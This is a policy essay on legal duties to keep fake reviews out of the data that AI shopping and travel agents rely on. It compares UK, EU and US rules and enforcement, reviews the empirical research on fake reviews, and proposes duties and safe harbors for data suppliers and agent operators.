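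A buyer with a legal duty to examine its data supplier will want evidence, which gives the supplier a commercial reason to document its checks. However, the buyer can examine a well-written policy more easily than it can find out how many fake reviews got through.

### Does the duty cover an agent's answer?

An agent's summary of hotel reviews probably counts as consumer review information, because it is derived from reviews and the operator makes it available to the user. If an AI summary on Tripadvisor's own page qualifies, a similar summary in ChatGPT should too.

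The CMA already includes search services among publishers, and the words "by any means" would weaken an argument by the operator that answering one person in a private conversation is not publishing.

It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that recommends the hotel without mentioning reviews. The Act covers information that reviews have merely influenced, so a ranking that gave weight to the 4.4 stars seems to be covered. Read literally, the same words could cover almost any recommendation from a model whose training data included reviews, though a court might require a closer connection between the reviews and the recommendation.

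The steps that count as reasonable would then depend on where the reviews came from. An operator that licenses Yelp's reviews could study how Yelp screens them. An operator whose agent reads a forum may find no screening policy, so it might have to exclude the forum, give it less weight or look for confirmation elsewhere. In the UK, OpenAI's statement that it does not verify the reviews ChatGPT summarizes would be a poor defense, and it would do better to cite its instruction to one shopping model to avoid spammy sites.

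The CMA's guidance on agents, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), does not discuss fake reviews. It treats a business as responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A booking site therefore could not simply blame the AI company that sold it an agent for a misleading answer. In one of the guidance's examples, a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals should disclose what data it searched, how much of the market it covered, how it ranks results and any links it has with suppliers.

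The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published the same day, uses a personal shopping agent as a case study. The legal risks include undisclosed limits on the agent's data and hidden incentives behind its recommendations. The suggested safeguards include strong audit logs.

When Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to such products. Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer after talks with the regulator. Suppliers should explain an agent's limitations both at sign-up and during use. An operator could do this by warning users that reviews may be unreliable, but a warning would not replace the steps that the Act requires of publishers.

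### What the CMA has done

The CMA secured its best-known commitments under older law. According to its case page, *Online reviews*, the CMA began examining review sites in May 2020 and opened formal cases against Amazon and Google in June 2021. Google signed undertakings (binding promises to the regulator) on 19 December 2024, three and a half years after its case opened. Amazon signed on 8 May 2025, after almost four years.

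In undertakings that the CMA announced on 24 January 2025, Google agreed to penalise businesses for fake reviews as well as delete the reviews. A UK business that Google catches using fake reviews to boost its rating gets a prominent warning on its profile and can't receive new reviews. Repeat offenders lose all their reviews for at least six months. Google also bans people who repeatedly post fake reviews of UK businesses, wherever they live, and must report to the CMA for three years.

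These penalties give a dishonest hotel manager more to lose. If a platform deletes only his dozen fake reviews, he is back where he started, but if it also removes his 72 genuine reviews for six months, he is much worse off than if he had never cheated. An AI agent would benefit from the warning only if Google's data included it or the agent read the profile page.

Google's undertakings cover reviews of businesses and services on Google Search and Maps, but not product reviews. Amazon's, announced on 6 June 2025, cover products in its UK store. According to the CMA, Amazon promised to detect and remove fake reviews quickly and to act against "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches one product's reviews to a different product. The FTC had dropped its proposed ban on this practice. Amazon can ban sellers who break its rules.

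The 2024 Act gave the CMA the power to decide, without going to court, that a firm has broken consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. In the US, the maximum penalty depends on how many violations the court counts.

The clearest sign that the new law has changed firms' behavior comes from the CMA's check of more than 100 review publishers. The regulator sent advisory letters to 54 firms, and 90% made changes in response, according to its press release of 27 March 2026, *Fake and misleading reviews*. Those changes could range from a rewritten policy to a new detection system. The CMA did not report whether fake reviews became less common afterward, or whether similar firms that received no letter also made changes.

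On the same day, it opened five investigations:

| Firm | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader and Feefo (two cases) | Whether some one-star reviews went unpublished and did not count toward ratings |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews |
| Just Eat, a food delivery platform | Whether its system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' ratings |
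| Pasta Evangelists, a food company | Whether it offered discounts for five-star reviews without disclosure |

The CMA is investigating both Feefo, which moderated the reviews, and Autotrader, the car marketplace that displayed them. Agents get their data through a similar arrangement. Feefo provides review services to more than 6,500 brands, so a fault in its moderation could affect many other sites.

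As the CMA describes them, none of the five cases is mainly about a platform that failed to stop fake reviews posted by third parties. The duty to prevent such reviews is where UK law differs most from the US rule, and it is therefore still largely untested.

The CMA had planned to report on the cases in September. On 14 October, Cochrane (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Direct consumer enforcement*, that all five were continuing and that an update would follow "in the coming months". The CMA had imposed fines of more than £11.8 million in its consumer cases since April, but the settlements Cochrane describes concerned pricing. The fines at least make the threat of a penalty for misleading reviews more credible.

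### The EU's narrower duty

The EU added two bans on misleading reviews to its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in 2019, which have applied since May 2022. Point 23b of the directive's annex prohibits businesses from stating that reviews come from people who used or bought the product unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Point 23c prohibits promoting products with false reviews or by misrepresenting genuine ones.

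Point 23b applies only to firms that claim their reviews come from real customers. Another article of the directive requires businesses that show reviews to disclose whether and how they check this. A platform can comply with that article by admitting that it does not check, though in the UK the same admission could be evidence of a breach.

If an agent describes a hotel as "top rated by real guests", its operator is making the kind of claim that point 23b covers, so the operator would need to have checked that the reviews came from real guests. The operator could also fall under point 23c if its model summarised mixed reviews as very positive to win bookings.

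The table compares the three systems.

| | US Consumer Review Rule | UK Act | EU points 23b and 23c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform shows a stranger's fake review | Exempt if merely hosting | Illegal without reasonable steps | Illegal if it claims real customers without checking |
| Average rating includes fakes | Exempt if merely hosting | Covered as review information | Covered if it misrepresents the reviews to promote products |
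| Reviews moved to a different product | No specific ban | Can be misleading publication | Probably misrepresentation |
| Favorable reviews shown first | Not suppression | Can be misleading publication | Possibly misrepresentation |

EU authorities checked 223 websites shortly before the new points applied. In January 2022, the European Commission reported that the authorities could not confirm that 144 of the sites were doing enough to ensure that reviews were authentic. Repeating the check on the same sites would show whether their practices had improved, but not whether they carried fewer fake reviews.

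A planned Digital Fairness Act could eventually change the EU's consumer rules. The Commission's 2025 consultation on it concentrated on problems such as manipulative design, influencer marketing and subscriptions, and a UK-style duty for review platforms was not a main topic.

### Does requiring a booking help?

The best evidence on hotels comes from a difference between two companies' own policies. Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it, while Tripadvisor accepted them from anyone. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same US hotels on both sites.

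Different ratings on the two sites don't prove fraud, since their users may have different tastes. The researchers therefore looked at which hotels had the largest differences. An independent hotel with a small owner has more to gain from faking reviews than a large chain, which risks damage to its whole brand. Suppose, using invented figures, that independents get five stars in 45% of Tripadvisor reviews and 40% of Expedia reviews, a gap of five points. If the gap for chains is two points, the extra three points for independents may reflect reviews they faked.

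The study found that independent hotels with small owners had a larger share of five-star reviews on Tripadvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels with large owners did. Hotels with a competitor close by had relatively more one- and two-star reviews on Tripadvisor, which suggests that some businesses were posting fake negative reviews of their neighbors.

This is fairly good evidence that requiring a booking deters fakes. But the study inferred fakes from patterns without identifying individual fake reviews, and its data is more than a decade old. No law made Expedia require a booking. A law requiring every site to do the same would also stop honest guests who had booked elsewhere from posting reviews.

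### What happens when sellers refund the purchase

Proof of purchase worked less well on Amazon. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product and posted five-star reviews, and the seller then refunded the price, sometimes adding a commission.

The products' ratings and review counts rose briefly. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, by which time the seller had already benefited.

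To test whether the reviews caused extra sales, the researchers used a brief period when Amazon deleted reviews much more aggressively. Sellers who happened to be buying reviews at that time got less of a boost than usual, and comparing them with the others showed that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. Most of the fake reviews had apparently promoted poor products rather than just helping good new ones get noticed.

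The study suggests that how quickly a platform deletes reviews matters as much as how many it deletes. A platform that removes 90% of fakes after four months may help buyers less than one that removes 60% on the first day. Amazon's promise to the CMA to detect fakes quickly addresses speed.

People still trade fake reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that operate "in plain sight", often through Facebook. Sellers still offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. It is unclear whether the market has shrunk or grown since He and colleagues studied it. In the UK, the CMA considers it illegal for a social media site to knowingly let people sell such services, so it can act against the site as well as Amazon.

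### Why more removals can mean more fakes

Trustpilot (2026), a large review platform, removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. That was more than one in ten of the reviews it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Trustpilot reported removing 4.5 million in 2024, so removals rose by 73% in the year the UK duty took effect.

The increase could be good or bad news for buyers. Suppose that in 2024 people submitted 10 million fakes and Trustpilot caught 45% of them, leaving 5.5 million on the site. The table shows three ways it could then have removed 7.8 million in 2025. All the figures except the removals are invented.

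| What changed in 2025 | Fakes submitted | Share caught | Fakes left on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fakes, same detection | 17.3 million | 45% | 9.5 million |
| Same number of fakes, better detection | 10 million | 78% | 2.2 million |
| More fakes and better detection | 13 million | 60% | 5.2 million |

The count of removed reviews would also rise if a stricter filter deleted honest reviews by mistake. The motive to cheat may be growing as well. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports Trustpilot's finding that reviews are becoming commercially important beyond review sites because people use AI to research purchases. Language models also make fakes cheaper to write. The number of fakes could therefore rise even if a duty were working well.

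Outside researchers can count some review removals without relying on a platform's own figures. Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software, and Cartelis tracked nearly 5 million Google reviews in the US and Europe for two weeks in August 2026, according to Sterling's *Review Removals, SMB Misalignment, AEO a Mistake?, Local Product Inventory, ChatGPT Search* (2026). Within seven days, 1.95% of new reviews disappeared, according to Rijo's *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (2026).

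The share of reviews that were fake could differ from 1.95%, because Google may have blocked other fakes before anyone could see them and may delete more after the first week. If Google's deletions took as long as Amazon's once did, a seven-day count would miss most of them.

Google introduced a rule in April 2026 that affected reviews naming staff. The study found that these reviews disappeared at almost the same rate as other reviews (1.01 times), Rijo reports. This may be because businesses stopped asking customers to name employees, or because Google did not enforce the rule strictly.

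Estimates of how common fake reviews are vary too widely to show whether duties on platforms have modestly reduced them. In its March 2026 press release, the CMA cited an estimate that up to 50% of online reviews are fake, several times the low end of the UK government's estimate. If a duty cut fake reviews by a fifth, the drop would be much smaller than the gap between these figures.

### The FTC's forecast

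The FTC had to estimate the costs and benefits of the Consumer Review Rule before adopting it, so its analysis is a forecast and can't show what the rule achieved. The two main gains for consumers in the analysis are better purchases and time saved because people can rely more on summary ratings. The analysis also covers benefits to competition and the costs of compliance, such as the time businesses spend reviewing their practices.

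In the dispute with the Interactive Advertising Bureau over these costs, the presiding judge noted an argument that the outcome of the rulemaking might be the same even if the costs were more than double what the FTC assumed.

The forecast would be different for a law that made platforms liable. The US rule doesn't require a host to screen reviews, so its compliance costs don't include building a system to detect fake reviews posted by third parties. A UK-style duty would cost platforms more but might also prevent more harm. The balance could change again as people use agents, because an agent already saves them the time of reading reviews, and more of the benefit would have to come from better purchases.

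### How to measure the effect of a duty

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a legal duty. The hotel study compared company policies, the Amazon study used a temporary change in deletions, and Trustpilot's figures have no comparison group.

Google's undertakings may offer a better test. Its new penalties applied first to UK businesses, and the company planned to extend them to others, including EU businesses, by the end of 2025. Researchers could compare the two groups before the extension. In a hypothetical case, if suspicious five-star reviews fell from 12% to 9% for UK hotels and from 12% to 11% for similar French hotels, the penalties might explain two points of the three-point fall in the UK. The test would work only if nothing else affected the two countries differently. The UK Act took effect in April 2025, so researchers would need to separate its effect from the undertakings',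 perhaps by looking at the first three months of that year.

The price of fake reviews would be another useful measure. If platforms caught more fakes, businesses would probably have to pay more for each one that stayed online. Researchers could track what brokers charge and how long their reviews last, without relying on platforms to decide which reviews are fake. A higher price would also be direct evidence that cheating had become less attractive to someone like the Lisbon manager.

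## Could data suppliers be given a duty of accuracy?

Lawmakers could require data suppliers to screen reviews, pass on corrections and disclose what they have checked. Requiring them to guarantee that every review is true would not work, because a platform can often confirm that a guest stayed at a hotel but not whether she slept well. US law already assigns responsibility for data that passes between firms in credit reporting, home insulation, online marketplaces and hotel pricing.

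### Credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the files that lenders consult before making a loan. A bank that reports a customer's missed payments is a "furnisher" of data. A consumer reporting agency, such as Equifax or Experian, compiles data from many furnishers and sells reports to lenders.

The Act gives each of these firms a different duty. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of furnishers of information to consumer reporting agencies* (2018) bars a furnisher from reporting information that it "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is inaccurate. A customer's complaint alone is not reasonable cause. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but it does not have to guarantee that its reports are accurate. A lender that turns someone down because of a report must tell them which agency supplied it. States may add to the furnisher's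 duties, according to the FTC's *Notice to Furnishers of Information*.

Anyone who finds an error can dispute it with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate. The agency must pass the dispute to the furnisher within five business days, and the furnisher must investigate and reply. The agency must then correct or delete any information that is wrong or that it can't verify.

Only government bodies can enforce a furnisher's basic duty to report accurately to credit reporting agencies, according to Consumer Attorneys' *The Statutory Architecture of Furnisher Duties Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b)*. Consumers can sue a furnisher, such as a bank, only for mishandling a dispute that reached it through one of those agencies.

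A review platform such as Tripadvisor is more like a credit reporting agency than a furnisher, because it passes on what strangers wrote, while a furnisher such as a bank reports from its own ledger. The agent operator is more like the lender that uses the agency's report. The agency's duty to follow reasonable procedures would therefore suit a platform better than the furnisher's duty would. The lender's duty to name its source would also carry over to the operator. A traveler who knew that the report of quiet rooms came from Tripadvisor would know where to complain.

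The dispute process would work poorly for reviews because it relies on people checking their own files. Someone whose credit report lists a debt she never owed has reason to dispute it. The Lisbon hotel would dispute the eight complaints about the nightclub but leave alone the dozen reviews its manager wrote. If platforms had to delete whatever they couldn't verify, the hotel could remove all eight complaints just by disputing them.

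### Home insulation

The FTC's home-insulation rule deals with sellers that repeat an R-value they didn't measure. The R-value indicates how well insulation resists heat flow. The rule dates from 1979, and breaking any part of it is an unfair or deceptive practice, according to eCFR's *Labeling and Advertising of Home Insulation*.

Section 460.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *R-value tolerances*, lets a seller that isn't the manufacturer rely on the manufacturer's R-value data unless the seller knew, or should have known, that the figures were wrong or came from the wrong tests. Under section 460.19(e), a manufacturer is liable for a claim about energy savings if it had no reasonable basis for the claim when it made it. Other sellers are liable only if they know or should know that the manufacturer had no reasonable basis (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The FTC cited both provisions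 in its commentary on the Consumer Review Rule, which uses the same "should have known" test.

An agent operator can't verify all the data it receives, much as a hardware store can't run a laboratory test on every roll of insulation. The operator could rely on a supplier's figures for confirmed stays, for example, unless something looked wrong. But the insulation rule depends on a standard test, and none exists for fake reviews.

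The rule also allows a piece of insulation to have an R-value up to 10% below the advertised figure. That tolerance would be far too loose for star ratings, because a hotel that deserved 4.0 stars could display 4.4. The manager's fakes raised the Lisbon hotel's rating by only 0.1, and even a change that small can sway an agent.

### Sellers' identities and hotel prices

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to collect and verify identifying details from their larger sellers, such as bank account, tax number and contact information, and to suspend sellers that don't provide them. It covers sellers that make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods and $5,000 in revenue from them on the marketplace within a 12-month period.

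Operators could run similar checks on any merchant that sends them a feed. This would make it harder for a banned merchant to return under a new name, which most sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulation planned to do. But the Act covers goods, not hotel rooms, and a seller who passes an identity check can still lie, as the Lisbon manager could, since he does run the hotel and would pass easily.

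Extending the checks to reviewers would stop reviews from invented guests, but it would also put off honest guests. A traveler who wants to report food poisoning may not want to upload a passport first.

The FTC's rule on deceptive fees (16 CFR Part 464), one of the laws behind the Hopper case, is stricter about hotel prices. Any business that offers, displays or advertises a price for short-term lodging must show the total, including compulsory fees but not necessarily taxes or optional extras. If the Lisbon hotel charges $190 plus a compulsory $25 cleaning fee, the advertised price must be $215. The wording seems broad enough to cover an agent that quotes the price to US customers.

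This duty falls on whoever displays the price, even if another firm calculated it. The rule has no "should have known" test, although the FTC would still have to prove knowledge to obtain a fine. Leaving out that test is reasonable for prices, because compulsory fees add up to one correct total. An operator can compare that total with the checkout page, but has no equivalent page for checking whether a room is quiet.

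A rule about presentation would be easier to extend to AI agents. It could require an agent that displays a rating to show how many reviews the rating is based on and how many of those came from confirmed stays. It wouldn't remove any fake reviews, but it would make operators ask their suppliers for these numbers.

### Who would pay for the fake reviews?

These laws suggest a duty on suppliers, a duty on operators and a safe harbor, which protects a firm from liability if it takes certain precautions. The table applies all three to a guest who books the Lisbon hotel on the agent's advice, can't sleep and loses $40. It assumes that nobody can make the manager pay and that each firm did its job, except where noted.

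| What happened | Supplier duty only | Operator duty only | Both duties and a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor screened carefully but missed the fakes | Guest | Guest | Guest |
| Tripadvisor ignored clear signs in its account data | Tripadvisor | Guest | Tripadvisor |
| The operator ignored a credible report | Guest | Operator | Operator |
| The fakes were on a blog, with no warning signs and no reports | Guest | Guest | Guest |

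The guest still bears the loss in two of the four cases because these duties require only reasonable care. Strict liability would protect her in all four, but it would also make firms pay for fakes they couldn't reasonably have found.

### A reasonable-steps duty on suppliers

Under a duty of accuracy, any firm that sells or licenses reviews, or ratings based on them, would have to take reasonable steps to keep out fake reviews. This resembles the UK duty on publishers, but a US law could apply it specifically to data sold to other firms. The supplier would also have to mark which reviews came from confirmed purchases, and notify every data customer when it deleted a fake review from its own site.

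Suppose the Lisbon manager posts all twelve reviews from the hotel's own internet connection, and Tripadvisor licenses them to an operator without checking. Tripadvisor would be liable. The supplier can probably catch this scheme most easily, because the operator never sees the account data. If the manager instead asked twelve friends to post over a year, Tripadvisor might have done everything reasonable and still missed the fake reviews, so the guest would bear the loss.

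The *SCAM Act* (2026), a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Ruben Gallego, shows how Congress might define reasonable steps. A platform that accepted payment for a fraudulent advertisement would be liable for displaying it if the platform had failed to take such steps. Platforms would have to verify each advertiser's identity, use both automated and manual detection, look for impersonators and give users a tool for reporting suspicious ads. All of these except the identity check would suit a review platform without much change.

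**A duty of accuracy should cover facts about the reviewer, such as whether she stayed at the hotel and whether anyone paid her.** Her opinions are harder to verify. A bank can look up whether a customer paid a debt, but no record shows whether a hotel lobby was charming. The Consumer Review Rule already distinguishes between misrepresenting an experience and giving an insincere opinion. A supplier that confirmed the reviewer's stay would have met that part of the duty even if she exaggerated the noise.

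**Small suppliers may leave.** In the earlier worked example, cleaning its data costs a supplier $100,000 a year. A site that earns $50,000 a year by licensing reviews of Portuguese guesthouses couldn't afford that and would probably stop licensing them. A law could exempt small suppliers, as the INFORM Act exempts small sellers, but operators might then switch to exempt suppliers to save money. To prevent this, the law could require exempt suppliers to label their data as unscreened and make any operator that uses the data responsible for checking it.

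A large platform could also escape the duty by ending its licenses and leaving agents to read its public pages. Since the Ninth Circuit's ruling in favor of Perplexity, an operator might not need a license when its agent visits a page for a user. A duty that applies only to licensed data would therefore give both the platform and the operator a reason to avoid licensing.

**Section 230 may block the duty.** Reviews are other people's content, so a platform would argue that the statute protects it whether it displays or licenses them. Congress could remove that obstacle. The U.S. Senate bill would make section 230(c)(1), the main protection against liability for other people's content, unavailable in cases about fraudulent ads. It would keep section 230(c)(2), which protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith.

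If Congress did the same for reviews, a platform could be liable for leaving up a fake but usually not for deleting an honest complaint by mistake, so it would tend to delete too much. According to a congress.wiki summary of the bill, there is "a real risk that platforms will over-remove lawful speech" for the same reason. A law on reviews could reduce that risk by counting wrongful deletions when judging whether a platform's steps were reasonable.

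### A duty on operators to respond

An operator can't see who wrote a review, but it can respond to warning signs in the text and to reports from users, and a second duty would require it to do so. For example, it would have to investigate if half the reviews of a kettle described a toaster, or if a supplier's fraud score was high.

The U.S. Senate bill's timetable for handling reports of fraudulent ads could be adapted to agents. A platform would have 72 hours to investigate a report, then 24 hours to tell the person who made it what it had found. If the platform decided that the ad broke the law, it would have 24 hours from that decision to remove it.

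Suppose the first disappointed guest reports the Lisbon hotel to the operator on Monday. The operator finds that the agent called the rooms quiet because of a dozen reviews posted in the same week, and asks Tripadvisor to check the accounts. Under the bill's timetable, Tripadvisor would have to finish by Thursday and stop using any fakes by Friday. The first guest would get nothing from the operator. But if the operator ignored her report and sent the hotel two more guests a week for ten weeks, it would owe those 20 guests a total of $800.

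A debt of $800 won't worry a large company, and few guests would sue over $40. The bill would address this by letting people injured by an ad sue for their losses and requiring the court to award the winners their legal costs. The court could also triple the damages if the platform acted knowingly. A state's attorney general could sue for all the state's residents at once, which is the most realistic way to recover thousands of small losses.

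The law would have to define what an operator must do when it suspects a review is fake but isn't sure. According to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, described in a Consumer Reports (2026) handout on scams and platforms, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or higher, and charged higher rates to those it merely suspected. An operator with the same threshold would keep using reviews that were 90% likely to be fake. The law could require operators to leave uncertain reviews out of the rating until someone had checked them, rather than delete them.

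**Honest reviews may disappear.** The Lisbon manager could report the eight nightclub complaints as fakes. Many of the reviews a detector flags could also be genuine, as the earlier calculation showed. A report should lead to an investigation, not automatically delete the review. An operator should need some evidence before it discounts a complaint, and the guest who wrote it should have a chance to reply. The Consumer Review Rule has no penalty for abusing such reports, and a law that gave them more force would need one.

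**Open-web pages have no accountable supplier.** The duty on operators has an advantage here, because the operator decides what its agent reads even when it has no contract with the site. After someone reported the Apollo-9 wristband, the operator would have to stop recommending it. It would also have to look for other pages that made the same false claims, because the software behind the articles could publish another within minutes. The first people misled would still have nobody to claim from unless the warning signs had already been visible.

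**Free-speech law may limit the duty.** In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The court reasoned that booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful ones too. An operator held strictly liable for every fake review could make a similar argument. A duty to investigate credible reports of fakes is easier to defend, because the operator could still carry reviews it has no reason to doubt.

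### A safe harbor for checked sources

The insulation rule suggests a way to reward careful operators. An operator would avoid liability if it drew its reviews from suppliers that had passed an independent check, kept records and responded to reports. The operator would lose this protection once it knew or should have known that particular data was false.

The U.S. Senate bill has a similar provision for advertising. A platform could submit its detection program to the FTC, and if the agency approved it, the law would presume that the platform had taken reasonable steps. The platform would also have to show that it was following the program and giving it adequate resources.

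In the Lisbon case, the operator's records would show which reviews the agent had read, when it read them and which supplier they came from. If they came from a checked platform and nobody had reported a problem, the operator would owe the guest nothing. The records would help her, or a regulator, find out whether Tripadvisor had met its duty. They would also show whether the agent had reported the reviews accurately. If the supplier's data was right but the operator's model turned accounts of food poisoning into "spotless", the operator shouldn't get any protection.

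A safe harbor helps only firms that would otherwise face liability. Independent operators face little liability for other people's fake reviews today, so a safe harbor would give them little reason to pay for checked data or keep records. Congress would have to create at least one of the duties along with the safe harbor.

The check would be difficult to design. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has a written policy, but the policy may not work. Auditors could test this better by posting fake reviews of test listings, with the platform's knowledge but without telling its moderators which reviews are fake. If they posted 200 and the platform removed 140 within a week, it would have caught 70%. Professional fraudsters may be better than auditors at avoiding detection, so the result would be most useful for comparing platforms.

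Operators might also drop every source that hadn't passed the check. Large platforms can afford an audit, but the guesthouse site with $50,000 of revenue may not be able to, and a useful forum may have nobody to apply for one. The safe harbor could make small hotels harder to find. To limit this, the law could let operators use unchecked sources without the protection, or keep the protection if a checked source confirmed the claim.

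Keeping records creates a privacy problem because a log of hotel searches can reveal where someone will be and with whom. The operator could store the review identifiers separately from the conversation and delete both after a fixed period. That period would have to last at least until most guests had finished their trips and had time to complain.

### Could the FTC write these duties itself?

The FTC can make trade regulation rules under section 18 of the FTC Act, but the rules must define specific unfair or deceptive practices. They may also include requirements to prevent those practices, which could cover record-keeping. The agency may propose a rule only if it has reason to believe the practices are prevalent, a condition the FTC (2022) cited when it proposed its rule on impersonation scams. When it issues the final rule, it must also explain why the practices are unfair or deceptive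 and what economic effects the rule will have.

The FTC based its case for the Consumer Review Rule partly on years of enforcement against merchants, and most of the 42 relevant comments on its first notice supported going ahead. The agency has much less to cite against data suppliers. The Sitejabber case concerned a company that designed a misleading rating, not one that carelessly passed on fake reviews written by others. Luo and Chen's experiments don't measure how often real users' agents encounter false pages.

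Evidence of how common the problem is can come from studies as well as lawsuits. Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit, examined the 141 active passport couriers registered with the State Department and found that 120 (85%) used deceptive marketing. Researchers could put a fixed set of shopping and travel requests to the main agents, trace the reviews behind each answer and ask the platforms to check the accounts that posted them. If the platforms refused, the FTC could demand the information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which it has already used to study how platforms screen paid ads.

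Cost is another obstacle, because the FTC must analyze the costs and benefits of any proposed rule that would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. A duty that cost 1,000 suppliers $100,000 a year each would reach that threshold. A federal appeals court rejected the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions because the agency hadn't done this analysis at the proposal stage, according to Mondaq. If the FTC started work on a new rule in January 2027 and took as long as it did with the Consumer Review Rule, the new rule would take effect around the end of 2028.

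The FTC seems willing to write more rules. It published two early notices within two days in March 2026, one on rental-housing fees and one on subscriptions, which led the law firm Steptoe (2026) to conclude that it "has an appetite for rulemaking after all". It published a notice on food-delivery platforms in April.

The most relevant sign came on 24 September, when the FTC (2026) asked for comments on platforms' role in impersonation scams. Its existing rule covers scammers who pose as a government agency or a business. The agency is now considering whether to also regulate search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces, particularly for how they optimize ads. It announced no specific wording and left open other ways of acting, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). Comments closed on 30 November.

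In the notice, the FTC argued that platforms profit from optimizing ads whether or not the advertisers are legitimate, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). The agency said platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*. Truth in Advertising supports new rules and gives the example of a Google search for "passport application". The top sponsored result was from a private company called Gov+, which had paid Google for the ad, and it appeared above an ad the State Department had also paid for.

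The argument would apply fairly well to an agent operator that earned a commission on the noisy Lisbon room. It is weaker for a platform that hosts the manager's reviews, since he paid nothing to publish them, but becomes stronger again when the platform sells those reviews to operators.

*FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*, by the technology policy group TechFreedom, sets out the main legal objection. TechFreedom says the FTC claims that section 230(c)(1) protects only passive hosting, not curating or recommending other people's content. It also says that all but one of the federal appeals courts to decide the question have rejected that view. If the FTC's view prevailed, agents would be among the services most exposed, because they select and recommend content. A platform that licensed an unranked feed might still count as a passive host.

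The FTC's theory could also help operators by giving them a First Amendment defense. The exception, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), treats a platform's recommendations as its own speech, which is why Section 230 doesn't protect them. The First Amendment protects a company's own speech, but not misleading advertising. An operator that earns nothing from a booking could argue that its agent's advice isn't advertising.

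None of this shows that the FTC wants a duty specifically for AI agents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that it was too early for new laws on them. In August he had warned that social media companies could face lawsuits and fines for "burying their head in the sand" about fraudulent ads (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*). His warning concerned companies that knowingly ignore fraud, so it supports a duty to respond to reports more than a duty to screen everything.

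Members of the public can also petition for a rule. PolicyRisk's *Lone Petitioner Urges FTC to Expose AI's Sneaky Customer Profiling* (2026) lists one petition for a rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI to profile customers or change prices, and another about automated decisions and record-keeping. As summarized there, neither petition includes a duty to check reviews.

### Congress and the states

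Congress could avoid the FTC's prevalence requirement by amending Section 230 directly. The SCAM Act, a Senate bill, is the closest current model, and a draft in the U.S. House (2026) contains some of the same findings. But the SCAM Act covers only ads that a platform was paid to display, so it wouldn't apply to the Lisbon manager's reviews. It also defines a platform as a service that predominantly provides a forum for users' content, which might include Yelp but probably not ChatGPT.

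Congress could adapt the bill to review data by applying it when a firm is paid to supply reviews, instead of when it is paid to display an ad. That would create the supplier's duty. Adding agent operators to the firms the bill covers could create the operator's duty. Congress would still have to decide whether to include agents that earn no commission and use only free sources.

States can already act under their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, many of which are modeled on Section 5, as Mondaq points out. These laws often let consumers sue, which the FTC Act does not. A state legislature could go further and impose a duty of accuracy on data suppliers without first proving that careless supply is prevalent nationwide. The SCAM Act would leave such state laws in place.

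Section 230 is a bigger problem for the states than for Congress, because it overrides conflicting state laws and only Congress can amend it. A state could more safely require a supplier to describe truthfully how it checks its data, since any false statement would be the supplier's own. The FTC has warned companies against altering AI outputs to comply with some state AI laws, but it would struggle to argue that removing fake reviews makes an agent less accurate.
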